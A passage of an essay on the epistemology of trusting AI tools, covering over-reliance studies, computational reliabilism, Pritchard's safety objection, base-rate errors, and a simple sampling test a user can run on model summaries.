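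The trial in Pakistan shows over-reliance among trained doctors, but not necessarily faith. A doctor whose AI is usually right will sometimes follow it into a mistake, as they would a good colleague. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers. Whether the doctors in Pakistan relied on their AI too much depends on how often it is wrong in ordinary use, which their trial couldn't measure because it made half of the AI's suggestions wrong.

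In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. Yet only 46% of all respondents were willing to trust AI systems. Lee and See's distinction is useful here because much of this unchecked reliance may come from haste rather than belief. The 66% also includes people who left trivial output unchecked, such as a birthday message. And the people who reported mistakes had noticed and admitted them, unlike believers who explain away every error.

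### Relying on other people's tests

Nobody can test everything they use. People cross bridges and take pills without testing either, and it would be foolish to demand more of someone who asks an AI model for a recipe. They can rely on tests that others have run, on the tool's record, or on a maker that would suffer if the tool failed. London argues that doctors can rely on drugs nobody fully understands, because others have tested them.

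*In Large Language Models We Trust?*, published in Communications of the ACM, applies the reasons for trusting a person to machines. Competence depends on whether the machine passes tests of its specifications, and sincerity depends on whether its makers have kept their word and been open about how they built it. Care has no equivalent, since a machine can't care about its user.

Each kind of borrowed trust can be misplaced. Epic's published figures for its first sepsis model didn't hold at every hospital. Thirty years of flying didn't prove that the Nimrod was safe. A maker may be formally accountable and still word its promises so that nobody can show it has broken them. A user who relies on borrowed trust should at least ask whether somebody tested the same version on similar work and would have published a bad result.

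The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a theory, called computational reliabilism, of when such trust is justified. He and Nico Formanek set it out in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is about computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that people are still justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produced them gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and agrees with measurements, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán later applied the theory to medical AI.

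An old problem for theories of this kind is how to specify which process has to be reliable. The same language model may be good at finding termination clauses but invent details in a biography. Stating a claim's operating conditions solves this fairly well. The process is then this version of the model reading English commercial leases under 50 pages, and someone can measure how often it makes mistakes.

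### Whether generative AI is reliable enough

Communications of the ACM questions whether anyone can state such conditions for a language model. Chip makers can find the speed at which a chip starts to make errors and warn customers not to exceed it. Researchers haven't found a similar "safe operating range" for language models, which sometimes make things up and present them as fact. The article reports that early experiments could reduce the rate of such errors to about 15%, but that figure is old, and a single rate for all uses isn't very useful. As the article says, no known restriction on prompts guarantees a true answer, but a company that can tolerate a few errors doesn't need a guarantee. According to the article, extensive testing could establish a model's error rate.

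Pritchard raises a deeper objection while granting that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that it is usually right. On this view, trust also requires safety, meaning that the result couldn't easily have been wrong. Suppose someone believes that their lottery ticket has lost because the odds against it are enormous. They are almost certainly right, but they don't know it, since the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. They would know if they read the result in a good newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers. Pritchard compares a model's answers to the guess about the lottery. They are usually true because the model imitates experts, but it produces them without regard to whether they are true, so they could easily have been false.

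Pritchard also gives the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. This is less convincing than the lottery, because no sensible skydiver would accept one failure in every hundred jumps, however solidly the parachute was made. The example works better if the parachute has opened on a million jumps and nearly failed on each. A skydiver should still worry, because a slightly damper day might make it fail. Fragility is then a reason to doubt that a tested error rate will hold when conditions change.

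A tool that is usually right can also be wrong often when it gives one particular answer. Suppose 950 of 1,000 leases have a termination clause, and the assistant misses 2% of them, or 19. It also correctly reports no clause in the 50 leases without one. Of its 69 reports of "no termination clause", 19 are therefore wrong, which is more than a quarter. A paralegal who has heard only that the assistant misses 2% of clauses would trust those reports far too much. Somebody could catch all 19 errors by reading those 69 leases, without checking the other 931.

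Pritchard likewise recommends combining generative AI with independent support, as skydivers carry a second parachute, and holds that people can gain knowledge this way. Durán's side would say that a company with good test results is already justified in relying on the assistant. For most purposes the company doesn't have to settle which of them is right about knowledge, because on either view somebody must have run a test that the tool could have failed. Without such a test, a reliabilist has no grounds for calling the process reliable, and Pritchard can't tell a careful newspaper from a careless one.

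### A test for one user

A user who can't find such a test can run a small one. For example, someone might use an AI model to summarise long reports for work. Before checking any summaries, she writes down the model's version, the kind of report, what counts as an error, how many errors she expects and how many would make her stop. She might write, "I expect a serious mistake in one summary out of 50. If I find five or more, I'll stop using summaries I haven't checked."

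She then picks 50 old summaries with a random number generator. She should read each report and note its main points before looking at its summary again, because the doctors' results suggest that a wrong answer can easily mislead someone who sees it first.

If the model really makes a serious mistake in 2% of summaries, she has less than a 1% chance of stopping by bad luck. If it makes one in 20% of them, she has a 98% chance of catching it. The test is weaker between those rates, and a model that gets 10% wrong would pass about 43% of the time. If a 10% error rate is too high for her work, she needs a larger sample.

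Writing down how many mistakes she expects also lets her see how well calibrated she was. If she expected one mistake and found seven, she has been trusting the model too much. If she expected ten and found one, she has probably wasted a lot of time checking and can rely on the model more.

The same approach doesn't work well for speed. If a programmer timed herself on 20 tasks, tossing a coin to decide which to do with AI, she could detect only an enormous effect. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and still had an uncertainty of about 18 percentage points either way, which would grow to roughly 65 points with 20 tasks. She can check for herself whether the code works, but she mostly has to rely on other people's trials to learn whether AI makes her faster.
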